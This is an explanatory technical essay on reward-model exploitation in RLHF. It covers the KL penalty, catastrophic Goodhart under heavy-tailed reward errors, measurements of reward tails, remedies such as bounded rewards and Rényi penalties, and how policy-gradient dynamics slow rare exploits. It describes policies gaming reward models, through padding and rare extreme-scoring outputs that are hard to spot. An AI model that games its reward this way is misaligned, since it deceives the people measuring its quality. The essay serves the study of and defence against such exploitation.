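# Implicit regularisation as a defence against reward-model exploitation in RLHF

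## What are reward-model exploitation and implicit regularisation?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human preferences that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they pick, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is an approximation, so it scores some bad responses highly. Reward-model exploitation means raising the score through these errors. The standard safeguard adds a penalty to the training objective for moving far from the starting model. Implicit regularisation is a possible second safeguard that adds nothing to the objective. It is the tendency of training to reach some solutions and not others that score equally well or better, because of where training starts, how it updates the model and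 when it stops.

### From comparisons to a policy gradient

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI started with GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text, and trained it to imitate example answers to instructions (supervised fine-tuning), using roughly 10,000 examples by Lambert's count. People then compared responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the reward model on these comparisons. Finally, the language model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model's parameters to raise the scores.

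A reward model is usually itself a language model with a small extra layer that turns its last internal state into a single number r. The usual assumption about how scores relate to human choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

When two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will split evenly between them. When one leads by 2 points, it predicts that people will choose that response 88% of the time. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the comparisons. This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it, and no particular score means "good". The comparisons cover only the kinds of text that people saw, so the score for text unlike any of these is an extrapolation.

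The policy is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. The base policy π₀ is the model at the start of reinforcement learning, in InstructGPT the supervised one. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty, a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the base policy's. For one prompt it is

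KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

with the sum over all responses y and the result in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions agree and large when the policy often gives responses that the base policy almost never gives. Take a response to which the base policy gives probability 1/1000. A policy that always gives it has a divergence of log 1000, about 6.9 nats. A policy that gives it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy has a divergence of only 0.014 nats.

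OpenAI applied the penalty at each token when training InstructGPT, to mitigate overoptimisation of the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used β = 0.05, and 0.0325 with its larger reward models, where a weaker penalty worked better. At β = 0.05, the penalty for the 6.9 nats above is about 0.35 points of reward. If the reward is on the Bradley–Terry scale, a lead of 0.35 points corresponds to a predicted preference of 59% to 41%. On this objective, a response that beats the base policy's average score by that margin is worth making a thousand times more likely. The penalty discourages large moves for small gains in score, but it does not stop a policy from moving a long way when the score rises enough.

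Finding the best policy directly is out of the question, since the set of possible responses is far too large to search. Policy-gradient methods improve the policy a little at a time instead. The policy writes some responses, the reward model scores them, and each response becomes more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds a baseline, or less likely in proportion to how far it falls short:

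θ ← θ + α · E[ (r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x) ].

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, α is the step size, b is the baseline, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. Suppose four responses to one prompt score 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the baseline is their mean, 2. The update raises the probability of the response that scored 3 and lowers that of the response that scored 1. The other two contribute nothing to the update. With a KL penalty, implementations often subtract the penalty from the score before this step. PPO and GRPO, the most commonly mentioned methods, differ mainly in how they estimate the baseline and how they limit the size of a step.

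The formula averages over responses sampled from the current policy, which is what "on-policy" means. A response the policy never samples contributes nothing to the estimate, however high it would have scored. It can become more likely only as a side effect of updates on sampled responses, because the same parameters determine the probabilities of both.

### Proxy reward and true reward

Training maximises a score called the proxy reward. The true reward measures what the designers want, but nobody can compute it during training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) expresses the proxy reward as the sum of the true reward and an error. Reinforcement learning raises this sum, and the formula above does not distinguish an increase in true reward from an increase in error.

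Padding is the best-documented case of reward-model exploitation. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, 2023) studied three settings and found that longer responses accounted for much of the rise in reward during RLHF, mainly because the reward models had learned a correlation between length and preference from the comparison data. Using length alone as the reward reproduced most of the improvement over the supervised model on later evaluations. Longer answers may really have been better for those tasks, or the evaluations may have shared the reward models' bias, in which case part of the measured improvement was not real.

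A newer experiment, in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), separates the two somewhat better. Training with ordinary GRPO increased the average response of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark. A variant that rescales reward by length raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with responses averaging 1,178 tokens, a gain comparable to or better than that of ordinary GRPO. So most of the extra thousand tokens raised the proxy reward and did little else. Arena-Hard-Auto relies on a judging model, however, so its score is another proxy. Lambert mentions cruder exploits, such as repeating rare tokens that happen to raise the score because of quirks in how the reward model learned.

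Reward-model exploitation differs from overfitting in the usual sense. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that has learned to pad its answers will also pad them on new prompts, and the reward model will still score them highly because it wrongly rewards padding. Overoptimisation is the stage of training in which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Exploitation can begin before that stage, while real gains still outweigh the harm.

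### A preference that is not in the objective

Machine-learning theorists first encountered implicit regularisation in a simpler setting than RLHF. A large neural network can usually fit its training data exactly in many ways, and some of these solutions do well on new data while others do badly. All of them have zero training loss, so the loss alone does not determine which one training finds. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) attributes the outcome to the optimisation algorithm, and calls the effect implicit regularisation because it is a by-product of the algorithm that no term in the objective enforces.

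Two weights and one equation are enough to see it. Let the data require

w₁ + 2·w₂ = 5,

and let the loss be the squared error (w₁ + 2·w₂ − 5)². Every point on a line in the plane has zero loss: (5, 0), (1, 2), (3.4, 0.8), (−95, 50). Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 2). From (3, 0) it ends at (3.4, 0.8). In both cases this is the point on the line nearest to the start.

This happens because the gradient is 2·(w₁ + 2·w₂ − 5) times the vector (1, 2), which is perpendicular to the line of solutions. Gradient descent therefore moves straight to the nearest point on the line and stops there, where the gradient is zero. Training from either start never reaches (−95, 50), for example, although it is also a perfect solution. The same holds for linear regression with any number of weights, provided the steps are small enough to converge. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) gives a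 short proof for stochastic gradient descent, which uses one data point at a time.

This preference depends on the procedure as much as on the problem. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) points out that coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, may find a different solution to the same least-squares problem. In the example, if it starts at the origin and adjusts w₁ first, it ends at (5, 0), more than twice as far from the origin as (1, 2). The solution also depends on how the model represents its weights. Suppose each weight is written as a square, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and gradient descent runs on the u's in tiny steps from equal values close to zero. A result that the 2021 survey reports then implies that training ends near (0, 2.5), the non-negative solution with the smallest sum of weights.

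Training also does not always stay near its starting point. In logistic regression on data that a straight boundary can separate, no finite weights minimise the loss, which keeps falling as the weights grow. Under gradient descent, the weights grow without bound, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Their direction approaches that of the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes, whatever the starting point, so gradient descent still favours a particular solution.

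*Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (2026) defines implicit regularisation as algorithms behaving as though an explicit regulariser were present. This describes the two-weight example exactly, with distance from the start as the penalty, but a similarly exact description may not exist for deep networks. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) notes that there may be no simple penalty that reproduces what gradient descent does, and cites research in which several different effects have to balance. Training may also prefer a flat minimum of the loss, where small changes to the parameters barely raise it. When training maximises a reward instead, the counterpart is a flat maximum.

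### Early stopping as shrinkage

Training can also end before it reaches any solution, and for least squares the effect has an exact formula. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, studied gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. Starting at zero, the weights move towards the least-squares solution at a different speed in each direction. The speed depends on s, an eigenvalue of the data's covariance-like matrix XᵀX/n, which measures how much the data vary along that direction. The remaining gap shrinks at a rate of s times its own size, so after time t a fraction exp(−s·t) of it is left, and training has fitted the fraction

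1 − exp(−s·t).

Ridge regression reaches something similar by explicit means. It adds λ times the squared length of the weight vector to the loss, and it fits the fraction s / (s + λ) in each direction. Setting λ = 1/t puts the two side by side, and both then depend only on the product s·t:

| s·t | Stopping at time t | Ridge penalty of 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 80% |
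| 10 | over 99.9% | 91% |

Early stopping and ridge regression both barely fit the weakly supported directions. Early stopping fits the well-supported ones more fully, and no single λ makes the two columns agree for every s. Even so, Ali and colleagues proved, without assumptions about the features, that the risk of gradient flow (the expected squared error of its estimated weights) is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression at every stopping time. They also showed that a stopped run exactly solves its own penalised problem, in which the penalty on each direction is s / (exp(s·t) − 1) and shrinks as training continues.

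The formula also applies to the two-weight example, where the eigenvalue is 5 along (1, 2) and 0 along the line of solutions. Training never moves the weights along a direction with eigenvalue 0, so they end at the solution nearest their starting point. If a direction has a small positive eigenvalue, training eventually moves the weights along it unless it is stopped early enough.

Stopping early helps if real improvements lie along directions that are learned quickly and exploits lie along directions that are learned slowly. In least squares, there is reason to expect a similar pattern, because noise distorts estimates most in the slow directions, where the data barely vary. There is no such assurance in RLHF. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, for example, response length under GRPO grew steadily throughout training. Padding is easy to reach from the base policy and earns reward from the start,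 so stopping earlier reduces it but doesn't cleanly separate it from the real gains.

### Existing, scoring best, and being reached

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than any exponential, then some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no KL divergence from the base policy, and a true reward no better than the base policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues note that these are one family among many high-scoring policies, and that the outcome "depends on RL training dynamics". They conclude that the KL term alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

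Implicit regularisation is one possible reason that training might never arrive at a bad policy, even if that policy is the best by the objective, much as gradient descent from the origin never arrives at (−95, 50). The comparison has two weaknesses. First, all the points on the line have the same loss, so once training reaches one of them, it has no gradient towards another. An exploiting policy may score strictly higher than the current policy, in which case reaching it depends on whether a path of small, sampled improvements leads there, and how long that takes. Second, gradient descent in the example stays close to its starting point in the space of weights, but a small change in a language model's weights can greatly change what it writes.

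The answer matters in practice because the explicit safeguard, the KL penalty, is becoming less common. Lambert reports that many developers who adapted RLHF code to train reasoning models, where the reward often comes from checking an answer, have switched the penalty off. The objective in those runs contains only the proxy reward, so any restraint on the policy has to come from the reward itself or from how training proceeds.

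## Which bad policies does a KL penalty fail to rule out?

A KL penalty limits how much probability a policy can shift away from the base policy's usual responses, but not how high the favoured responses score. A policy can therefore raise its average score a great deal by making a few extremely high-scoring responses slightly less rare. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. When X is heavy-tailed under the base policy, a policy can raise its score this way with very little KL divergence.

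### How a tiny divergence can buy a large reward

Formally, a distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every a > 0,

exp(a·x) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

Power laws and the log-normal distribution are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. A reward on a language model's output cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, because a finite context length allows only finitely many responses, so the reward has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

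Their Theorem 1 starts from any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. It states that another distribution exists with a mean as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the first as small as one likes. The proof constructs it. Choose a threshold t and a constant c. Multiply the probability of every reward above t by the same factor, so that together they have probability c/t, and scale down everything below t to make room. The mean rises by roughly c or more, because a probability of about c/t has moved to values above t. If q is the original probability of exceeding t and p = c/t is the new one, the divergence is

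KL = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For large t, the divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/q). Under a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as the threshold t increases, but the gain in the mean does not.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base policy's reward exceeds a threshold t with probability 1/t², and the new policy's does so with probability c/t, where c = 5. Rewards above the threshold average 2t. At t = 1,000, the base policy exceeds the threshold once in a million responses and the new policy once in 200. This raises the mean proxy reward by about 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.038 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the new policy exceeds the threshold only once in 200,000 responses. The gain is still about 10, but the divergence falls to about 0.00007 nats. With β = 0.05, the KL penalty is then less than 0.000004 points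 of reward.

The same recipe fails on light tails:

| Base policy's chance of exceeding t | Gain in mean reward | KL at t = 1,000 | KL at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² (heavy) | about 10 | 0.038 | 0.00007 |
| exp(−t) (light) | about 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| standard normal (light) | about 5 | about 2,500 | about 2.5 million |

When the reward has an exponential tail, moving the threshold outwards does not reduce the KL divergence needed for a given gain in mean reward, and with a normal tail the divergence needed soon becomes very large. By Theorem 2, for light-tailed rewards in general, the mean reward is bounded if the KL divergence is bounded, and it returns to its original value as the divergence goes to zero.

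These results are about distributions of numbers, but a policy is a distribution over text. Theorem 3 extends them to policies using two features of RLHF: adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, and the reward depends only on the finished response. One can therefore multiply the probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its reward, then compute the token probabilities that generate the new distribution. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the new and original distributions over responses equals the divergence between their reward distributions.

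Catastrophic Goodhart (Corollary 1) follows when the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, because the change in average true reward then vanishes as the divergence does (Theorem 2). For a normally distributed true reward with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of D nats can change the mean by at most √(2D). This bound is 0.28 for the policy at t = 1,000 and 0.012 for the one at t = 1,000,000. These results don't require the error to be independent of the true reward.

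"Catastrophic" means that the optimisation was worthless, and the result need not be worse than the base policy. But this reassurance depends on the true reward being light-tailed on its low side too. A response that does a million points of damage lowers the average by 5 if it occurs once in 200,000 answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post that preceded the paper, offers no guarantee for a heavy-tailed true reward, which could go to minus infinity.

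The post also notes that such a policy would be hard to recognise from its outputs, since it nearly always behaves like the base policy. A commenter objected that training would have to sample the extreme responses to learn them, and that rewards large enough to change the policy should be easy to catch as outliers. The reply accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult".

### Why light-tailed, independent errors are harmless in the limit

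When a best policy for the KL-penalised objective exists, it is the base policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(U/β) = π₀(y) · exp(V/β) · exp(X/β).

If the reward model's error X is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(X/β) is infinite, so the objective has no upper limit and no best policy exists. If X and the true reward V are independent and their tails are light enough, the reweighting splits into one factor that depends only on V and another that depends only on X. Responses with high true reward then gain probability however the error is reweighted.

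Suppose the true reward V and the error X are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. At β = 1, the best policy raises the average true reward by 1 and the average error by 4, with a KL divergence of 2.5 nats. At β = 0.5, the increases are 2 and 8, with a KL divergence of 10 nats. Error accounts for four fifths of the rise in the proxy reward in both cases, but the true reward still rises as the penalty weakens. More generally, Theorem 4 implies that if the error is independent and light-tailed and the true reward is unbounded, the true reward of the best policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero.

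The tail of the error also matters when, instead of using a KL penalty, one conditions on a proxy reward above some threshold, a case Kwa and colleagues also consider. Under slightly stronger assumptions, and with error independent of true reward, raising the threshold returns the expected true reward to its original average if the error is heavy-tailed, and increases it without bound if the error is light-tailed. A sum of heavy-tailed variables tends to be large because one of them is extreme, so a very high proxy reward mostly reflects a very large error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach a similar conclusion by studying the correlation between a goal and its measure as optimisation proceeds. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

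Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, shows the same division with a finite amount of selection. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proved that, for a bounded true reward and independent error, normal errors let the true reward climb towards its maximum as N grows. Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, lead to a plateau above the average, and heavy-tailed errors eventually return the true reward to the average. The type of tail determines this limit, but a moderate amount of optimisation may never come near it. In the paper's simulations with Student-t errors, which are all heavy-tailed, the true reward turned down within 512 samples when the distribution had 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, but was still rising at 512 samples when it had 30.

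### Errors that depend on quality

Real reward models probably violate the independence assumption. For example, the error is larger for padded responses, so it depends on a feature that also affects quality.

Independence can't be replaced by the weaker condition that the error averages zero at every level of true reward. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample. Let the true reward V be standard normal. When V lies between −1 and 1, let the error be normal with mean zero and variance 4, and otherwise let it be zero. The error is unbiased and light-tailed. But when V plus the error reaches 10, the cause is almost always a mediocre response with a large positive error, because V alone exceeds 10 with a probability of only about 10⁻²³. The paper says the expected true reward tends to 0 as the threshold on this total rises. A direct calculation gives 1, the top of the noisy band, because a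 response with V near 1 needs a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold. Either way, the true reward stops rising, whereas with independent errors it would grow without limit.

Gui and colleagues analysed proxies with normally distributed errors whose spread varies with the true reward. The highest scores then come from whichever quality level has the widest errors. If that level is below average, best-of-N does worse than picking at random. This happened in their simulations, in one case with a proxy that still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

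Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, have a version for questions with right and wrong answers. If scores are normal within each group, and wrong answers score lower on average but vary more, then selection helps at first and later fails. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly

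N = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, the crossover comes at about 3,000 samples. If their standard deviation is 1.5, it comes at about 7 samples.

Lighter-tailed errors are not always safer. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which large errors occur mainly where the true reward is small, and lighter-tailed errors then make the true reward fall towards zero faster.

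Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in 2023 that optimising against small reward models eventually lowers the true reward. Kwa and colleagues' theory implies that this should not happen if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. The tails that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light, so they suspect that the errors are not independent, perhaps because responses with large errors trigger features in the reward model that people actively dislike. They add that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors that open ones lack.

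### What measurements of reward tails show

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences generated by a 7B Llama chat model. The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on generated text both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens had heavier tails than a normal distribution and included an outlier, but the Hill estimator, a statistic computed from the largest values to detect power laws, gave no clear sign of one.

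Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores as highly as possible. The best sequence scored only about 2.6 points above the average for the Llama model's own text, and its log-probability under that model was about −1,340. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time gains 0.026 points of reward at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. With the same divergence, a policy could always answer from the top 1 in 600,000 or so of the model's own responses, which would gain far more reward.

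They conclude that the rewards look light-tailed, which suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are too. Large errors and large true rewards could in principle cancel out, though they consider this unlikely. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The sample was also small enough to miss rare errors. If one response in a million scores absurdly high, 30,000 samples have a 97% chance of including no such responses.

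Most later measurements on ordinary responses point the same way:

- *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) found that scores for a single prompt resembled a mixture of two normal distributions, with all three reward models it used. It suspects that Bradley–Terry training pushes preferred and rejected responses into separate clusters.
- *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) looked at mathematics outputs from a small Llama model, scored by a newer open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. In nine examples the bulk of the scores was irregular, but the top 20% followed a normal curve closely.
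- *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plotted 8,192 scores for each of four prompts. All four distributions were skewed towards low scores, so the longer tail was on the harmless side. These scores came from the reward model that stood in for the true reward, however.

The results are different for unusual text. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored single tokens as responses and found distributions skewed towards high scores in every reward model tested, although skew alone does not make a tail heavy. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to attack an 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 with raw token sequences, most of them meaningless as text. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the policy's rewards became heavier than that of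 a normal distribution. This is limited evidence for catastrophic Goodhart, because a tail can be heavier than normal and still light, and the theorem concerns the tail under the base policy, not after an attack.

Papers also use the term "heavy tail" in incompatible ways. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) scales rewards to between 0 and 1, then estimates the tail for each prompt. It calls a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum, which has little to do with rare, enormous scores.

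Even if the tail were reliably light, dependence would still be a problem. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers. In six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than the average response. In one of the six, which involved a Starling 7B reward model, choosing the program it scored highest out of 32 produced a correct one 16.5 percentage points less often than choosing at random. The spread of the highest scores did not help to predict where such failures would occur, and detecting them requires knowing which responses are correct.

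Future rewards may well have heavier tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* gives the examples of financial returns and wealth, which are heavy-tailed in reality, and physics simulators in which agents exploit bugs to obtain values thousands of times larger than normal. Rewards from a judge that rates on an unbounded scale could also be heavy-tailed, since a policy might get the judge to output an extremely large number.

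### When catastrophe becomes likely

Kwa and colleagues think the ordinary penalised objective is more likely to make reward and KL divergence both grow without limit than to cause catastrophic Goodhart. Unlimited growth in both may allow the true reward to grow too. Whether gradient training can find the policies with near-zero divergence is a separate question.

Kwa and colleagues single out some other objectives as more dangerous. One maximises a bounded function of the average reward, such as a sigmoid, minus the KL divergence. Once the average is high, the sigmoid is almost flat, so the policy can improve only by reducing the divergence. In the example with the 1/t² tail, if the rewards are shifted so that the base policy averages zero, the policy at t = 1,000,000 achieves 0.9999 out of a possible 1. A policy that can improve only a normally distributed true reward with a standard deviation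 of 1 achieves at most 0.53, because improving the true reward increases the divergence. Every near-optimal policy under this objective has a true reward close to the base policy's.

Capping the KL divergence is also dangerous, and so is repeatedly adjusting the coefficient β to hit a target divergence, as some early RLHF work did. By Theorem 2, the cap bounds the true reward, but it does not bound the proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how severely. At the cap, the policy can make its exploits more severe only by lowering quality or exploiting less often. Once the proxy reward is large, lowering quality reduces it less than exploiting less often does, so they expect the true reward to end near the base policy's. This is an argument about incentives, not a proof. Under a heavy tail, a policy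 can reach arbitrarily high proxy reward using a tiny fraction of the permitted divergence, so it could use the rest to improve quality and score just as well.

### Changing the objective

The simplest remedy is to bound the reward. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a response that appears once in 200,000 answers can add at most 0.000005 to the average, so a policy has to exploit the reward model often to gain much. Exploiting it that often can incur a large KL penalty. For example, if the base policy produces an exploit once in a trillion responses, using it in a tenth of all answers adds about 2.4 nats of KL divergence. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.12 points, which is more than the 0.1 points the policy could gain.

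Bounding the reward does not prevent exploits that are already common, and without the KL penalty it does not stop a policy from giving the top-scoring response every time. It can also distort the goal, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of a stock-trading agent that has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if developers clip its profits.

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* proposes another remedy, which is to cap the ratio of each action's probability to its probability under the base policy. This resembles Jessica Taylor's quantilisers (2016), which limit the loss compared with the base policy even if an adversary chooses the errors. In the running example, the policy at t = 1,000 makes extreme responses 5,000 times more likely, and the one at t = 1,000,000 makes them 5 million times more likely. A cap of 100 rules out both. Under that cap, the mean reward can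 rise by at most 18, however large t is, and a harm that occurs in one in a million responses under the base policy can occur in at most one in 10,000. The cap has to apply to whole responses, because if each token could become 1.1 times as likely, a 200-token response could become about 190 million times as likely.

Zhang and colleagues replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large probability ratios:

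D_α(π ‖ π₀) = (1/(α − 1)) · log Σ π₀(y) · (π(y)/π₀(y))^α, with α > 1.

At α = 2, the divergence is about 3.3 nats for the policies at both t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000, so it no longer falls as exploits become rarer. Zhang and colleagues proved that limiting this divergence bounds the proxy reward for a class of tails that includes many heavy ones, though not power laws such as 1/t².

In another experiment, a 1.5B model was trained with GRPO after the magnitude of each reward was raised to a power of 6, 8 or 10, which preserves the ranking of responses but makes the tail heavy. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it rose and typically levelled off. The collapse came as the policy moved away from the base policy, so it was ordinary overoptimisation rather than the kind that occurs at near-zero divergence.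 Both types of penalty used β = 1, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so the Rényi penalties were also stronger, which may explain some of their benefit.

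## Would gradient training reach those policies?

Catastrophic Goodhart requires a policy that makes some extreme responses thousands or millions of times more likely than the base policy does. Policy-gradient training can only reach such a policy through many small updates, and the size of each update depends on how often the policy already gives the response. For the simplest version of this training, we can calculate exactly how fast the probability of a rare exploit grows.

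### The growth rate of a rare response

Take one prompt and a finite table of possible responses. Each response i has its own adjustable number θ_i, its logit, and the policy gives it with probability

p_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ_j exp(θ_j).

Language models use the same function, called softmax, to turn logits into probabilities for the next token. Let r_i be the proxy reward of response i, and J = Σ_j p_j·r_j the mean reward. Raising θ_i slightly raises p_i at the rate p_i·(1 − p_i) and lowers every other p_j at the rate p_i·p_j. The mean reward therefore changes at the rate

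∂J/∂θ_i = p_i·(r_i − J).

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, start from the same formula. If training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, each logit moves at exactly this rate. The logarithm of p_i is θ_i minus a term that all responses share, so

d log p_i / dt = p_i·(r_i − J) − C, where C = Σ_j p_j²·(r_j − J).

C is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which responses gain probability relative to others. That depends on p_i·(r_i − J), the response's current probability multiplied by its advantage over the mean reward. The logit of a response that the policy almost never gives has little effect on the mean reward, so gradient ascent, which moves each logit in proportion to that effect, barely changes it.

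In the running example with the 1/t² tail, treating everything above t = 1,000 as a single response gives that response a probability of one in a million and a reward of 2,000, the tail's average. If the mean reward is close to zero, its growth rate is 0.000001 × 2,000 = 0.002. A response with probability 0.1 and an advantage of 1 has a rate of 0.1, which is 50 times faster. Treating the tail as one response also overstates how fast the exploit grows. If a thousand different responses shared that probability equally, each would grow a thousand times more slowly.

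Raising the threshold to t = 1,000,000 gives a reward of 2 million with probability 10⁻¹², and the rate falls to 0.000002. Any reward distribution with a finite mean eventually behaves like this, because t·P(U > t) is at most the part of the mean that comes from rewards above t, and that part shrinks to zero as t increases. The construction behind catastrophic Goodhart needs a high threshold to make the KL divergence vanish, so this kind of training approaches the policies with the smallest KL penalty most slowly.

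A KL penalty barely changes these rates early in training, because its gradient is zero while the policy still equals the base policy.

A language model applies the softmax to one token at a time, so it has no separate logit for each response. Suppose every unfinished response had its own table of next-token logits. Training would then raise the logit of each token leading to the exploit, and the exploit's probability would grow faster. If the exploit is the only source of reward, a direct calculation shows that the growth rate rises by at most a factor of log(1/p), about 14 for a one-in-a-million response. The rate of 0.002 becomes at most 0.028, still well below 0.1.

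### Natural gradients reverse the order

Natural policy gradient is an alternative that rescales the gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the policy's distribution. In the table, the rescaling cancels the factor p_i and leaves

d log p_i / dt = r_i − J.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) identifies this rule with multiplicative weights, an older algorithm that multiplies each option's weight by a factor that depends on how well that option did. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) writes one update as multiplying p_i by exp(η·(r_i − J)), where η is the step size, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. It also describes the method as mirror ascent, in which each step maximises η times the average reward, minus the KL divergence from the previous policy.

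| Response | Probability | Advantage | Policy-gradient rate | Natural-gradient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary good answer | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| rare exploit | 10⁻⁶ | 2,000 | 0.002 | 2,000 |
| rarer exploit | 10⁻¹² | 2,000,000 | 0.000002 | 2,000,000 |

Under the natural gradient, the response with the most extreme reward comes to dominate first. If no rarer exploit is present, the one-in-a-million exploit makes up half of all responses after 0.007 units of time. By then, an answer with an advantage of 1 has gained less than 1% relative to its neighbours. The rarer exploit needs only about 0.000014 units to reach the same share.

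So the protection comes from the ordinary softmax gradient, not from reward maximisation as such. Theorists who compare the two methods usually count the factor p_i as a defect. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill et al., 2019) shows how it slows learning when a bad action becomes good. In the experiment, a policy played matching pennies, a game of guessing heads or tails, against an opponent that switched from one side of the coin to the other 40% of the way through. When the policy also had a third action that always lost, the policy-gradient learner fell behind the best fixed choice by an amount that grew in proportion to the length of the game, while a multiplicative-weights learner's shortfall stayed constant. The new best action had become rare by the time of the switch, and the policy gradient raised its probability too slowly.

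RLHF might lose this protection under a different optimiser. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, regard the exact natural gradient as impractical for language models because it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, that matrix has 10¹⁸ entries. Hennes and colleagues avoided the matrix by changing one line of the usual algorithm so that the update bypasses the softmax. This gives the natural-gradient rates in the table and also works with neural networks, but they tested it on small card games, not language models.

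### How long the delay can last

The shared term C affects whether an exploit grows at all. Suppose the same table contains the ordinary good answer at 10% and the one-in-a-million exploit, with the remaining 90% of probability spread thinly over a great many worthless responses. C is then about 0.009, which is more than the exploit's own term of 0.002, so at first the exploit becomes less likely. By the time the good answer has gone from 10% to 90% of responses, the exploit has fallen to about one in nine million. Without the good answer, the exploit would have taken over after about 500 units of time, half of it spent doubling from one in a million to two in a million.

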